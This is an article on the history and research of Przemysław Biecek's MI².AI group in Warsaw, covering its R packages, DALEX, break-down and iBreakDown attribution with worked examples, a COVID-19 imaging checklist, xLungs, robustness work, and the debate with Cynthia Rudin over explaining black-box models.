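# MI².AI: a history of Przemysław Biecek's research group in Warsaw

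## How the group began at two Warsaw faculties

MI².AI (pronounced "M-I-square") is a research group in Warsaw that develops methods and software for explaining and testing predictive models. The statistician and computer scientist Przemysław Biecek leads it. Its members, mostly students, belong to the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw. The group has had several names, and Biecek has given more than one date for its start.

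A predictive model is a rule that a computer learns from past cases and applies to new ones. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and repayment history and return the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. Some models are simple enough to read because each input has a weight and the prediction is the weighted sum. Others, called black-box models, combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of parameters, and nobody can follow how the inputs lead to the output. Explainable AI, or XAI, refers to methods for finding out why a black-box model gives the outputs it does. *DALEX* (2018), a paper on software that the group wrote later, gives practical reasons for wanting such explanations. A very flexible model can pick up biases from the way people gathered the data, and examining the model's structure helps to find them. Knowing which cases the model handles badly also helps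 its builders correct it.

Most of the group's earliest work was statistical software and had little to do with explaining models. The group wrote it as packages for R, a free programming language for statistics. A package is a bundle of reusable functions, with documentation, that any R user can install with a single command.

### Biecek before the group

Biecek's Polish-language CV, *Wykaz opublikowanych prac naukowych, osiągnięć dydaktycznych, opieki naukowej nad studentami oraz doktorantami* (2022), lists two master's degrees from the Wrocław University of Science and Technology, both from 2003. One is in computer science, specializing in software engineering, and the other is in mathematics, specializing in mathematical statistics. A seminar on genetics for statisticians drew him to research, he recalled in *Zbudować więź ze sztuczną inteligencją*, an interview with CZIiTT, his university's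 technology-transfer centre. The professor who ran the seminar showed how data analysis could help with questions such as how hard an eggshell is or how much milk a cow gives. Biecek received his doctorate in mathematics in 2007. His advisers were Witold Klonecki in mathematics and Stanisław Cebrat in biology, he says in *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*. In 2013 he completed his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in medical statistics.

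Biecek moved to Warsaw in October 2008 to join the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics (MIM), where he headed the statistics department from 2011 to 2014. In October 2014 he also joined the Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science (MiNI) at the Warsaw University of Technology, which became his main employer. He kept his post at MIM, and the group grew out of his teaching at both faculties.

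He had also worked in industry, though accounts differ on when. *Przemyslaw Biecek*, a profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT, places his jobs at Samsung and the database company Netezza "before academia". That is hard to reconcile with his CV, which lists continuous university posts from October 2007. In the interview CZIiTT published, he described working in companies and universities at the same time for years, which seems more likely.

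From April to December 2013, Biecek held a fellowship at the OECD in France, where he studied how family and school factors contribute to pupils' results in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. He often used PISA data in his later examples. By then he was also known for his writing on R. His *Przewodnik po pakiecie R* (2007) was, by his account, the first book on the language printed in Polish, and it was in its fourth edition by 2017. He also published a book on linear models in 2013 and one on presenting data in 2016.

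Biecek put a good deal of effort into reaching people who would never become statisticians. He set up a foundation, SmarterPoland, because he thought that analysing data would become as basic a skill as reading or arithmetic. In September 2015, in *Articles by Przemyslaw.Biecek*, he told R users about a project to bring data-driven reasoning to secondary schools through the foundation's best-known characters, two fictional teenagers named Beta and Bit. Beta is level-headed, and Bit is a hot-headed hacker. They later appeared in books and comics. Also in 2015, more than 7,000 people took part in his two online courses on data analysis, *Pogromcy danych* ("Data Crunchers"). According to his CV, he also helped organize forty meetings of R enthusiasts at the two universities from 2013 to 2020. Each had two talks and an audience of 50 to 100.

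One such event was almost a rehearsal for the group. In 2015 SmarterPoland and MiNI invited students and graduates to spend a day analysing data in teams. Biecek's announcement, *The marathon of teams' data analysis*, listed three problems: why chemotherapy fails in some cancers, what influences results in the school-leaving exam in mathematics (with data on over 600,000 exams), and who visits Warsaw's Copernicus Science Centre. Biecek reported in the wrap-up that almost 60 people came and more than half stayed for the full 11 hours. The cancer teams spent much of the day preparing their data, and loading it nearly brought down the WiFi. Some of these teams continued the analysis after the marathon.

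### The name and the date

Biecek announced the group soon afterwards on the blog of deepsense.ai, the company that had sponsored the marathon. The announcement was a few lines above an article by a student, Witold Chodor, titled *Is there a limit to athletes' abilities in athletic running events*. Biecek wrote that he was "forming a group of students and grads interested in data analysis", the MI^2 Group, and that it was named after the two places its students came from, MIM and MINI. The name is read "MI squared" because both abbreviations start with MI.

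Chodor's article, a summary of a bachelor thesis, is a fair example of the group's early work. Chodor took the record times for eight distances, from 100 metres to the marathon, as they stood in each Olympic year from 1912 to 2012, and assumed that record time grows as a power of distance. Taking logarithms turned this into a straight line for each Olympic year, and a likelihood ratio test showed that a simpler model, in which only one parameter changed from year to year, fitted about as well. That parameter fell steadily over the century, so Chodor tried seven curves to find the value at which it would level off.

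At some distances, the best curve then predicted ultimate limits slower than records runners had already set by 2012. Chodor called this "complete nonsense" and went back to the residuals, the gaps between the model and the actual times. They were in the same direction at four distances, and Chodor corrected for that. Since the best curve still broke some of its statistical assumptions, the article also gave the limits from the second- and third-best curves. The group later specialised in examining models for faults.

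Biecek most likely announced the group in the spring or summer of 2015. The post has no date, but he posted on the blog roughly once a week, and the announcement comes after the marathon and after a post he wrote the day after RECOMB 2015, a conference on computational biology. The later limit comes from a package listing, RDocumentation's *sejmRP* (2015), which has a version from 27 September 2015 that already credits an internship in "MI2 Group" and gives the group's web address at MiNI.

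Biecek has since given two later dates for the group's founding. On the group's page *The Team*, he writes that he formed "the research group MI²" in 2016, and on *Przemysław Biecek*, his author page at the self-publishing site Leanpub, that he set up MI2-DataLab in 2017. These dates and 2015 can all be right if they refer to different things. In 2015 the group was a circle of students with a name and a website. By the end of 2016 it had a national research grant and paid posts to fill, so it is reasonable to count it as a research group from then. The 2017 date probably refers to the new name, or to when work on the grant got going.

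MI2DataLab appears to have been a new name for the MI^2 group rather than a separate body. A project site under the new name still introduced Biecek as leader of the "MI^2 group of data enthusiasts, mostly MSc and PhD students". The group's code also appeared under both names for years. The MI^2 group's old archive on the software-hosting site GitHub is labelled "pre-2021" and links to the MI2DataLab account for projects maintained after 2020.

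### MLGenSig, the first large project

The grant was for cancer genetics. The MI^2 group's *Call for collaborators for the MLGenSig project* (2016), dated 17 December, sought people to build machine learning tools for finding and validating genetic signatures: sets of genetic measurements that together predict something, here in oncology. The money came from OPUS 11, a programme of Poland's National Science Centre. (Biecek's CV files the project under another programme of the Centre, Sonata BIS, but the project number there follows the pattern of his other OPUS grant, so the call is probably right.)

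The size of the data made the work difficult. According to the call, there would be about 20,000 measurements of gene expression (how active each gene is), about 200,000 of methylation (chemical marks on the DNA that can switch a gene down) and about 2 million SNPs (places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter). No study has close to two million patients, and with so many more inputs than cases, some meaningless combination of inputs will always fit the existing cases perfectly. The group planned to use deep learning and ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models, to detect interactions between the kinds of data, such as methylation near the start of a gene changing how active that gene is. Most of the data would come from two public collections, Roadmap Epigenomics and The Cancer Genome Atlas. The marathon's cancer teams had also used the Atlas and found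 the work exhausting.

The call offered one three-year post for a PhD student, with a scholarship of about 3,000 złoty a month. It also offered two posts for master's students, with the job title "Data-Hacker", on one-year renewable contracts at about 1,000 złoty a month. The master's students' main duty was to develop new machine learning methods as R packages or Python libraries, and to maintain them. This was an unusual duty for a genetics project, since research software is often abandoned after the paper that introduced it is published.

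### What the early packages did

Students wrote much of this software, often as coursework. According to R-universe, the package GOpro, which finds the most characteristic functions for groups of human genes, came out of a thesis under the group's auspices. In January 2018, Biecek wrote in *Articles by smarterpoland*, the feed of the foundation's blog, that he had rearranged his courses so that students' projects would surprise him more often.

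The oldest package bearing the group's name is sejmRP, which Piotr Smuda developed during the 2015 internship. It collects data from the website of the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, and sorts them into four tables: deputies, votings, individual votes and speeches. In the version that Smuda and Biecek documented in *sejmRP* (2017), the database held 2,826,483 votes from 6,212 votings. Users did not have to collect the data themselves, because the package gave them read-only access to a copy on MiNI's server.

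A post on the deepsense.ai blog, *Data mining of the votes of Members of Parliament*, used the data to draw a phylogenetic tree, the diagram biologists use to show how similar the DNA of different organisms is. The post treated each deputy as an organism and the deputy's votes as DNA, with +2 for a vote in favour, −2 for one against, −1 for an abstention and 0 for an absence. It then measured the distance between every two deputies over some 6,000 votings. The codes are a judgement call, since they place an abstention much nearer to "against" than to "for", but the resulting tree reflected Polish politics. Deputies of the two governing parties shared a branch, the widest gap was between government and opposition, and Jarosław Gowin and Jacek Żalek, who had both changed parties, were far from their former colleagues. The code was published online with the pictures.

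The package archivist saves the results of an analysis so that they remain available after the analyst has moved on. Biecek and Kosiński (2017), in *archivist*, point out that rerunning the code, the textbook way to recover a result, often fails because the raw data are huge or restricted, the computation takes too long, or the software has changed. Their package stores a copy of any R object (a chart, a table, a fitted model) under a 32-character code computed from its contents, with tags for its type, its date and the objects it came from. An author can print a one-line command under a figure, and a reader who runs it gets the object itself to inspect or reuse. A team that has built dozens of competing models can search the archive for all of them and rank them by quality. Marcin Kosiński, who had helped to prepare the marathon, was at the Warsaw University of Technology.

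With factorMerger the group took on a standard statistical task, comparing the averages of several groups. Biecek had run into it in 2015 in a study of mouse neurons. *Mice, post hoc tests and diffograms* describes how he could not find an R function for plotting the comparisons he needed, so he wrote one. That study had four conditions and so six pairs to compare, but PISA's 65 countries make 2,080 pairs, too many for a readable chart. *The Merging Path Plot* (Sitko and Biecek, 2017) explains that the test results can also contradict each other: A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, while A does differ from C, so the three cannot be sorted into clean groups.

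Agnieszka Sitko, who wrote a thesis on the method at the University of Warsaw, worked in the opposite direction. The algorithm starts with a model in which every country has its own average. It merges the two groups whose merger would least reduce the model's likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed data), and repeats until one group is left. It measures the reduction at each step with the likelihood ratio statistic, 2·l(M₂) − 2·l(M₁), where l is the logarithm of the likelihood, M₂ the model before the merger and M₁ the model after it. Chodor had used the same test on the runners. The statistic's distribution is known for large samples, which gives a p-value for each merger, but these p-values are only a rough guide because the algorithm picked each pair for being close.

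The user must then decide where to stop. By default, the package picks the model with the lowest value of −2·l(M) + p·|M|, where |M| is the number of groups and p is the penalty per group, normally 2. The result is a tree in which every country belongs to exactly one cluster. Trying all pairs at every step is slow, so the package has faster variants, the fastest of which compares only neighbours in a sorted list. The package also handles proportions and survival times, which are more relevant than school results to a project on cancer.

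MLExpResso is the package that most closely matches the 2016 call. Aleksandra Grudziąż, a master's student at MIM, wrote it with Alicja Gosiewska. According to MI2DataLab's *Our projects*, it identifies genes whose activity has changed, regions of DNA whose methylation has changed, and regions where both have changed, and it plots the results. The same list also includes two packages for explaining black-box models, live and DALEX.

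## DALEX and the turn to explaining predictive models

### From charts of data to charts of models

The group came to explaining models partly through its genetics project. *Research grants*, the group's list of projects, describes a plan to build genetic signatures from random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. Such a signature is a black box, so a biologist cannot read directly from it which genes matter. Biecek acknowledges funding from that project's grant in *DALEX*, the 2018 paper that introduced the software of the same name.

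According to ELLIIT, Biecek had done research on visualising and exploring data, and he now applies that experience to predictive models. DALEX users can draw at least one plot that the group had already used for data. The group had used factorMerger to see which countries have similar PISA results, and the same plot in DALEX shows which Warsaw districts get similar predictions from a model of flat prices.

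Biecek was also unhappy with how people built models. Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, reduces modelling to submitting the most accurate model. In the longer preprint of *DALEX*, he argued that such tasks are easy to automate, and that people thought about modelling this way because they lacked tools for checking a model against expert knowledge of the subject.

In 2018 the National Science Centre began funding a second project, also called DALEX. It aimed to find the variables that matter most to a model's output, to explain a single prediction in a compact picture, and to enrich the diagnostic plots statisticians use to look for faults in a model. The name then stood for "Descriptive and model Agnostic Local EXplanations", where "local" means that an explanation covers one prediction. The package's name now stands for "moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation", which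 fits better because much of the package deals with whole models.

### How the software works

Tools for building models differ in the input they take, such as a table or a matrix, and in the output they return, such as a probability or a label. Anyone comparing a neural network with a random forest would normally need separate code for each.

In DALEX, the user first calls `explain()` with the model, some validation data, the true outcomes for those data, and a function that returns the model's predictions. This creates a wrapper with the same interface for every model. After that, DALEX only needs to be able to get the model's prediction for any chosen case. Biecek calls the methods model-agnostic because they use a model's inputs and outputs but never its internal structure.

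In the second step, the user applies one of the explanation functions to the wrapper. Some of these functions explain a single prediction. A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") profile, for example, plots how the prediction for one case changes as a single input varies, such as the floor area of a flat. A partial dependence plot averages such profiles over many cases to describe the whole model. To measure a variable's importance, DALEX shuffles its values among the cases, which breaks any link with the outcome, and records how much worse the predictions become.

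Each function returns a table, and a common `plot()` function turns it into a chart. If the user passes in results for several models, the chart shows them together. Biecek considered this comparison the package's distinctive feature, and his example in the preprint shows its value well. He fitted a linear model and a random forest to the flat prices, and their average errors were equal. The charts showed that the forest was closer on most flats but badly wrong on a few, with a tenth of its errors larger than the linear model's largest. They also showed that the year of construction mattered a great deal to the forest and hardly at all to the linear model. Price depended on the year in a way that a straight line could not fit, so the linear model had missed it. A modeller who sees this can add a transformed version of the year to the linear model.

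Biecek also put the group's earlier work to use, storing the paper's charts with archivist.

The group's first tools for Python users required both R and Python, and keeping the two installations working together was a nuisance (Biecek, 2020, *XAI in Python with dalex*). Wojciech Kretowicz and Hubert Baniecki therefore wrote a separate Python library. The paper on it, *dalex* (December 2020), lists five authors, four of them with student e-mail addresses. The library has the same wrapper and a regular naming scheme, in which `predict_parts` splits one prediction among the inputs and `model_parts` ranks the inputs for the whole model. It also added checks of whether a model treats groups of people differently, and Arena, a live dashboard for comparing models.

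### Break-down attribution

The function behind `predict_parts` goes back to *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018). The live package is a variant of LIME, a well-known method from 2016. It makes many copies of a case, changes one input in each, collects the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. The breakDown package instead does attribution, which means giving each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction.

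Break-down attribution starts from the model's average prediction. It fixes the inputs one at a time at the values of the case and records how far the average moves at each step. To fix an input, the software writes the case's value into every row of the data and averages the new predictions. Once it has fixed all the inputs, every row is a copy of the case, so the average has become the prediction itself. The recorded changes therefore always add up to the gap between the two. If S is the set of inputs already fixed, the credit for the next input j is

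E[f(x) | inputs in S and j fixed] − E[f(x) | inputs in S fixed],

where f is the model and E the average. In a chart of one flat's price in the 2018 paper on *DALEX*, the central district accounts for 1,042 of a total rise of 1,910 above the average, and the construction year takes away 55.

Writing values into rows ignores which inputs go together in real life. That flat had an area of 22 square metres, so the software also computed predictions for flats of that size with many rooms. Predictions for cases unlike any in the model's training data may not mean much.

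For a linear model the order of the steps makes no difference. Each input gets its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, whenever its turn comes. Other models are harder, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives a patient's risk, in per cent, as

Risk = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB,

where A and B are risk factors, equal to 1 if the patient has them and 0 if not. They are independent, and each is present half the time. The four possible risks are 10, 30, 20 and 70, with an average of 32.5. A patient with both factors has a risk of 70, so there are 37.5 points to share out.

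If A is fixed first, the average risk becomes 50, because patients with A have a risk of 30 or 70 depending on B. A therefore gets 17.5 points. Fixing B then raises the average from 50 to 70, so B gets 20. If B is fixed first, the average becomes 45, because patients with B have a risk of 20 or 70 depending on A. B then gets only 12.5 points, and A gets the remaining 25.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
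|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 17.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| B first | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Average of both (Shapley values) | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 |

The method in the last row comes from game theory. Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint effort by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, applies this to a model's inputs. Averaging removes the dependence on order but takes a lot of computation, since ten inputs already have 3,628,800 possible orders.

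Staniak and Biecek settled for one well-chosen order. In one version of their algorithm, each step fixes the input that moves the average furthest from its starting value. They described the result as an approximation of Shapley values that is easier to interpret, though they did not test this on readers. In the example, their rule puts A first because 17.5 is more than 12.5. A then gets less credit than B, even though it comes first for having the larger effect.

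### When inputs interact

Because of the term 30AB, factor B adds 10 points to the risk of a patient without A and 40 points to the risk of a patient with A. One number for B cannot convey both effects. An additive explanation gives only a share for each input, so it has to divide the joint effect between A and B. Shapley values divide it evenly, which is fair, but a doctor who sees only 21.25 and 16.25 cannot tell that there was a joint effect.

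Staniak and Biecek had conceded that additive attributions lose some information about such models. A year later, in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) treated this as a much more serious problem and criticised the group's own method as well as LIME and SHAP. Their main example was a random forest predicting survival on the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. In the group's method, travelling in second class lowered his chances by 7 percentage points with one order of inputs and raised them by 48 with another. Both results were correct by the method's rules. LIME and SHAP also gave conflicting results, even about whether the boy's age helped him.

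One remedy in the paper is to show how much an explanation varies with the order of the inputs. The software computes the break-down for many random orders and adds a bar showing the range of credits each input received. In the example with A and B, the bar for A would run from 17.5 to 25. Wide bars are a sign of interaction, since in an additive model every order gives an input the same credit.

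The other remedy is a new method, iBreakDown, which can give credit to a pair of inputs. It first computes the effect of fixing each input alone, then the effect of fixing each pair together, and subtracts the two single effects from the joint one:

interaction of i and j = E[f | i and j fixed] − E[f | i fixed] − E[f | j fixed] + E[f].

For A and B this is 70 − 50 − 45 + 32.5 = 7.5, which is how much A's credit changes with the order. The method then ranks single inputs and pairs by size in one list and works down it, skipping any entry that includes an input it has already used.

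In the example, A scores 17.5, B 12.5 and the pair 7.5, so the algorithm selects A, then B, and never uses the pair. The resulting chart is the same as the old one. The algorithm selects the pair only when its interaction is large relative to the separate effects. For example, two drugs might each lower a risk but raise it when a patient takes both: Risk = 40 − 10A − 10B + 30AB. Each drug alone scores 2.5 and the interaction 7.5, so iBreakDown shows a single bar of 12.5 for the combination. This is much more useful to a doctor than two small bars suggesting that each drug is slightly harmful.

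For the Titanic boy, the pair does win. In the new chart, age and class jointly contribute 53.5 points. Every chart must add up to the same total of about 56, so roughly 2 points are left for being a boy, which had subtracted 19 in both earlier charts. The order evidently still matters for variables outside the pair.

To find out how common the problem is, Gosiewska and Biecek fitted four models to each of 28 public data sets and explained 50 predictions from each model, 5,600 in all. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the rows in their tables add up to 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%. For the random forests alone, the figure is 51%. The method also found interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations of models that were additive by design. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. Boosted classifiers could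 also produce such interactions because they typically add up log-odds, and the effects are no longer additive once the model converts the sum into a probability.

Even at 36%, anyone who relies on additive charts will encounter the problem regularly. However, Gosiewska and Biecek thought the richer charts might be harder to read and called for cognitive studies.

### DrWhy.AI and the book

DALEX became the centre of a family of packages that the group named DrWhy.AI. Some connect DALEX to models from other systems, and some deal with one kind of model, such as random forests. The auditor package examines residuals, as Chodor had done with the runners' records. The drifter package checks whether the patterns a model learned from old data still hold in new data. The modelStudio package turns a wrapped model into an interactive web page with one line of code.

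The DALEX family of packages competed with others such as iml, which offers variable importance, partial dependence, LIME and SHAP in one package. *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey with examples on the DrWhy.AI site, covers both. Most of the individual methods in DALEX were developed outside the group, which mainly contributed the common interface, the comparison of models and the break-down family of methods.

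Keeping so many packages up to date has been difficult. According to R Observatory, a site that tracks R software, drifter was last released in May 2019 and localModel, another relative of LIME, in September 2021. DALEX itself went two and a half years without a release, from January 2023 to July 2025.

*Explanatory Model Analysis* (Biecek and Burzykowski, 2021) sets out the theory behind the packages. Tomasz Burzykowski is a biostatistician at Hasselt University in Belgium, where Biecek was a visitor in 2011 and 2017. According to the publisher's summary, the bottleneck in predictive modelling is now a lack of tools for exploring, explaining and examining models, rather than a lack of data, computing power or algorithms. The book covers single predictions first and then whole models, with code in R and Python, and Biecek and Burzykowski put a free edition online. Biecek has taught a course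 on explainable machine learning at MIM since 2019, and his CV describes it as based on the book.

The book won the Zdzisław Pawlak prize for an outstanding monograph in computer science, given by the informatics committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences. Biecek dates the prize to 2021 in one place in his CV and to 2022 in another, possibly because the committee gave the 2021 prize in 2022.

### How much people use it

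In November 2026 the Foundation for Polish Science (FNP) honoured Biecek for explaining data and AI to the public. In the announcement, *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska* (2026), Marta Baran said DALEX had been downloaded more than two million times. She did not say who had counted the downloads, over what period, or whether the figure included the Python version.

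The total of two million downloads probably includes the Python library. The R package was downloaded 108,900 times in the year to October 2026 from CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, according to R Observatory's *DALEX* page. At that rate, two million downloads would take about 18 years, but the package first appeared in February 2018. Either it was downloaded far more often in the past or the Python library accounts for much of the total.

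Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. One person can download a package many times, on several computers or after each update, and automated systems that test software often fetch a fresh copy for every run. CRAN's *DALEX* page also lists 18 packages that cannot run without it, most of them the group's own, so someone who installs modelStudio adds to DALEX's count too. DALEX in turn needs iBreakDown. Few people can have gone looking for iBreakDown itself, but in R-universe's figures for November 2026 it has 4,500 downloads to DALEX's 5,800.

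R-universe also counts about 1,300 scripts for DALEX, which is better evidence because somebody had to write them. A few of the packages that depend on DALEX come from outside the group, including tidysdm, which ecologists use to model where species live. These figures don't measure whether an explanation was right or whether anyone changed a model because of it. The use-case section of DALEX's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is empty, and the OECD says it does not vet the tools it lists.

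The group still maintains the software. Version 2.5.4 of the R package, its 32nd release, came out on 15 July 2026 and was the current version when CRAN (2026) ran its checks on 19 November.

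## From explainable to responsible AI, and the new name

By 2020 the group had tools for explaining almost any predictive model, but people still had to decide whether a model should be used. For example, a chart might show that a patient's predicted risk falls with age, but only someone who knows the disease can judge whether that is a discovery or a fault in the data. From 2020 to 2025 Biecek led HOMER ("Human Oriented autoMated machinE leaRning"), a project that aimed to help with such judgements. In the project's description in *Research grants*, he wrote that the field was still far from "deep explanations, confronted with domain knowledge".

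Some of HOMER's plans, such as comparing models and explaining interactions, continued the work on DALEX. Others went further, to automated audits of a model's fairness, bias and performance, and to using black-box models to help train models simple enough to read. The R package fairmodels, which Jakub Wiśniewski and Biecek described in 2022, does part of such an audit. It checks whether a yes-or-no classifier treats groups of people differently, compares several models, and includes methods for reducing bias. The group came to call this broader work responsible machine learning, which means building and checking models for fairness, robustness and transparency as well as accuracy.

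### The COVID-19 checklist

During 2020 many teams built neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 studies of such networks, all of which used explanation methods. The reviewers included two doctors from a paediatric radiology department, who looked at the images and the explanations.

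Much of the trouble was in the data. The median dataset had only 250 COVID-19 images. Some datasets mixed X-rays with CT scans, or children with adults, and some images had the wrong diagnosis. A less obvious problem was the direction of the X-ray beam. For a patient who can stand, the beam passes from back to front. For a severely ill patient in bed, it usually passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If a dataset mixes the two, a network can learn to recognise the beam direction instead of the disease's effects on the lungs, and it will still score well on test images from the same sources.

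Twelve of the 25 teams started from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. In one of their studies, this pretraining improved the results, but the network turned out to rely on irrelevant marks in the images.

Most of the explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction. One highlighted the collarbones, the shoulder blades and soft tissue outside the lungs. Another did not highlight the lesions that a radiologist had marked. Heat maps are useful if somebody acts on them, but most of the teams had published them without doing so. Only seven teams had consulted radiologists about their models, and only three had validated the explanations.

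The checklist has 22 questions, 12 for the model's developers and 10 for a radiologist. The developers answer, for example, whether they removed captions from the images, recorded the direction of every X-ray, and tested the model on a different database from the one they trained it on. The radiologist checks whether the images have the right diagnosis, whether the highlighted areas are inside the lungs, and whether they match the lesions. When Hryniewska and colleagues applied the checklist to the 12 studies published in journals, only two met the requirement for testing on a different database.

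The sample was small and excluded models without explanations. But a separate review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), supports the same conclusion. Every study it covered that used public datasets had a high or unclear risk of bias.

The group's list of grants also includes DeCoviD, a project from 2020–2022, but doesn't describe it. The project may be connected with the checklist, which a COVID-19 programme at the Warsaw University of Technology funded.

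### xLungs

In October 2021, the group began xLungs, an attempt to build a better system itself. The software would mark lesions on chest X-rays and CT scans, explain its findings in pictures and text, and let radiologists converse with it. The group also planned to check that radiologists worked well with the software. Biecek said in Warsaw University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence will help diagnose lung disease* that hospitals would get a first prototype within a year and a half and that a fully functional version would follow in three years.

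After three and a half years, the group had a very large collection of scans and a model named CTSegMate, as Research in Poland reported on 20 March 2025. According to Science in Poland's *Polish researchers develop AI model based on world's largest chest image database*, the system marks lesions and anatomical features on CT scans, measures them, and searches thousands of reference scans for similar cases. The data came from CDs containing some 40,000 scans taken of Polish patients between 2010 and 2018. Training took over 180,000 GPU-hours, or about 20 years on a single card.

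Science in Poland calls this the world's largest database of chest images, while the project's own site, xLungs, calls it only the largest in Poland. The smaller claim is safer, because 40,000 scans of about 300 slices each make about 12 million images, and Hryniewska and colleagues had listed a collection from the National Lung Screening Trial with 21 million. The Polish collection, at 40 terabytes, may still take up more disk space.

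The project scored 91 points in the evaluation for its funder, the National Centre for Research and Development, and was recommended for the third and last phase. This was the second-best score of five medical-imaging projects, according to gov.pl's *Lista projektów ocenionych przez Komitet Sterujący po fazie II realizacji projektów* (2025). Whether hospitals will use the system is much less certain. In 2024, Biecek was still looking for medical partners to help test and introduce it, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in the fight for healthy lungs*. The 2025 announcements include no figures for the model's accuracy or the time it saves, and they do not establish whether radiologists work better with it.

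### ARES and the red team

The heat maps in the COVID-19 studies misled people by accident, but the owner of a biased model may also manipulate explanations deliberately to make it look fair. In the ARES project ("Attack-resistant Explanations toward Secure and trustworthy AI", 2022–2026), the group aims to find where current explanation and fairness methods are open to manipulation, and to develop explanations that stay stable and that people can easily evaluate. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek had already shown in 2022 that the partial dependence plots in DALEX are vulnerable to manipulation. An auditor who sees only the explanations supplied by a model's owner therefore cannot rely on them. A 2024 survey by Baniecki and Biecek covers some defences that make explanations more robust.

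The group presents much of its testing on a page called *MI²RedTeam*. In computer security, a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points before somebody else does. MI²RedTeam has examined the privacy risks and robustness of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in pictures. In another study, it used SHAP to look for flaws in the best model from a competition on estimating soil properties from remote-sensing images, and then improved the model. In 2019, before the team had its name, the group tested how well language models cope with typing errors and found that models with high scores could still be fragile.

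### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use models people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. The imitation cannot be perfect, because then it could replace the black box. If it is right 90% of the time, nobody can tell whether a given case is among the other 10%. It may also produce the right output for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score that uses only those could produce the same pattern.

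She also denies that accuracy usually requires a black box. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well on data from a Florida county. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model.

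Not all of this applies to the group's methods. Break-down attribution computes its numbers by averaging the black box's own predictions, not by imitating it with a second model. Rudin would call these numbers "summaries of predictions", and she objects that such summaries can leave out too much. Gosiewska and Biecek had made a similar complaint about their own additive charts.

### RED and BLUE XAI

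Biecek and Wojciech Samek, of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, replied in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), which divides explainable AI into two cultures. BLUE XAI (responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst, Ethics) is for the people a model affects, such as a patient or a bank customer, so its explanations have to be simple. RED XAI (Research, Explore, Debug) is for developers and researchers. Its explanations may be complicated, but they have to be faithful to the model and give the developer something to act on. If a model ranks people for vaccination by their risk of dying from COVID-19, a patient might ask why others come first, while a developer would ask whether the model has learned something new about the disease or made a mistake.

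Biecek and Samek think that researchers neglect RED XAI, partly because reviewers demand user studies even for tools that only developers will see. Practice may differ from the literature here, since Rudin and her colleagues cite a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. The distinction has had some influence. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) adopts it, and *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) builds a governance scheme on it that puts compliance officers and auditors on the RED side.

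In the paper, Biecek and Samek also warn against assuming that there is one true explanation, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour, that a good method must reproduce. If the heat map differs from the outline, the fault may be in the model rather than the explanation method. This complicates the COVID-19 checklist, because a heat map over the shoulder blades fails it whether the method or the model is at fault, and the developer still has to find out which one to repair.

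They reply to Rudin in one paragraph, arguing that her criticism concerns BLUE goals, where people use explanations to make a doubtful model look acceptable. They consider RED goals completely different and say developers should examine every kind of model with these goals in mind, especially for high-stakes decisions. Elsewhere, they reject the division into interpretable models and black boxes because even ten parameters make a model hard to analyse and a readable model can still be biased.

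I don't think this can be the whole answer, given what Rudin wrote.

Rudin wrote that her paper was mainly about high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, the D in RED, so her argument is not limited to explanations for the public. She argued that a developer with a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She describes a spectrum of models rather than two kinds, and the ones she recommends are short enough to read.

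Still, a wrong explanation usually does less harm to a developer than to a defendant, because the developer can treat it as a hypothesis. If a heat map suggests that a network is relying on a caption on an X-ray, the developer can remove the caption and see whether the prediction changes. Rudin gives a similar example of a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and she concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this. The greater danger is that a reassuring explanation leads the developer to stop looking. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites a study in which data scientists misread the output of explanation tools and became overconfident.

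The position paper has no real answer to Rudin's main point, that nobody should deploy a black box where a simple model would do as well. But the two sides are not far apart, since HOMER's plans included using black boxes to train interpretable models, and Rudin accepts black boxes as a step in exploring data.

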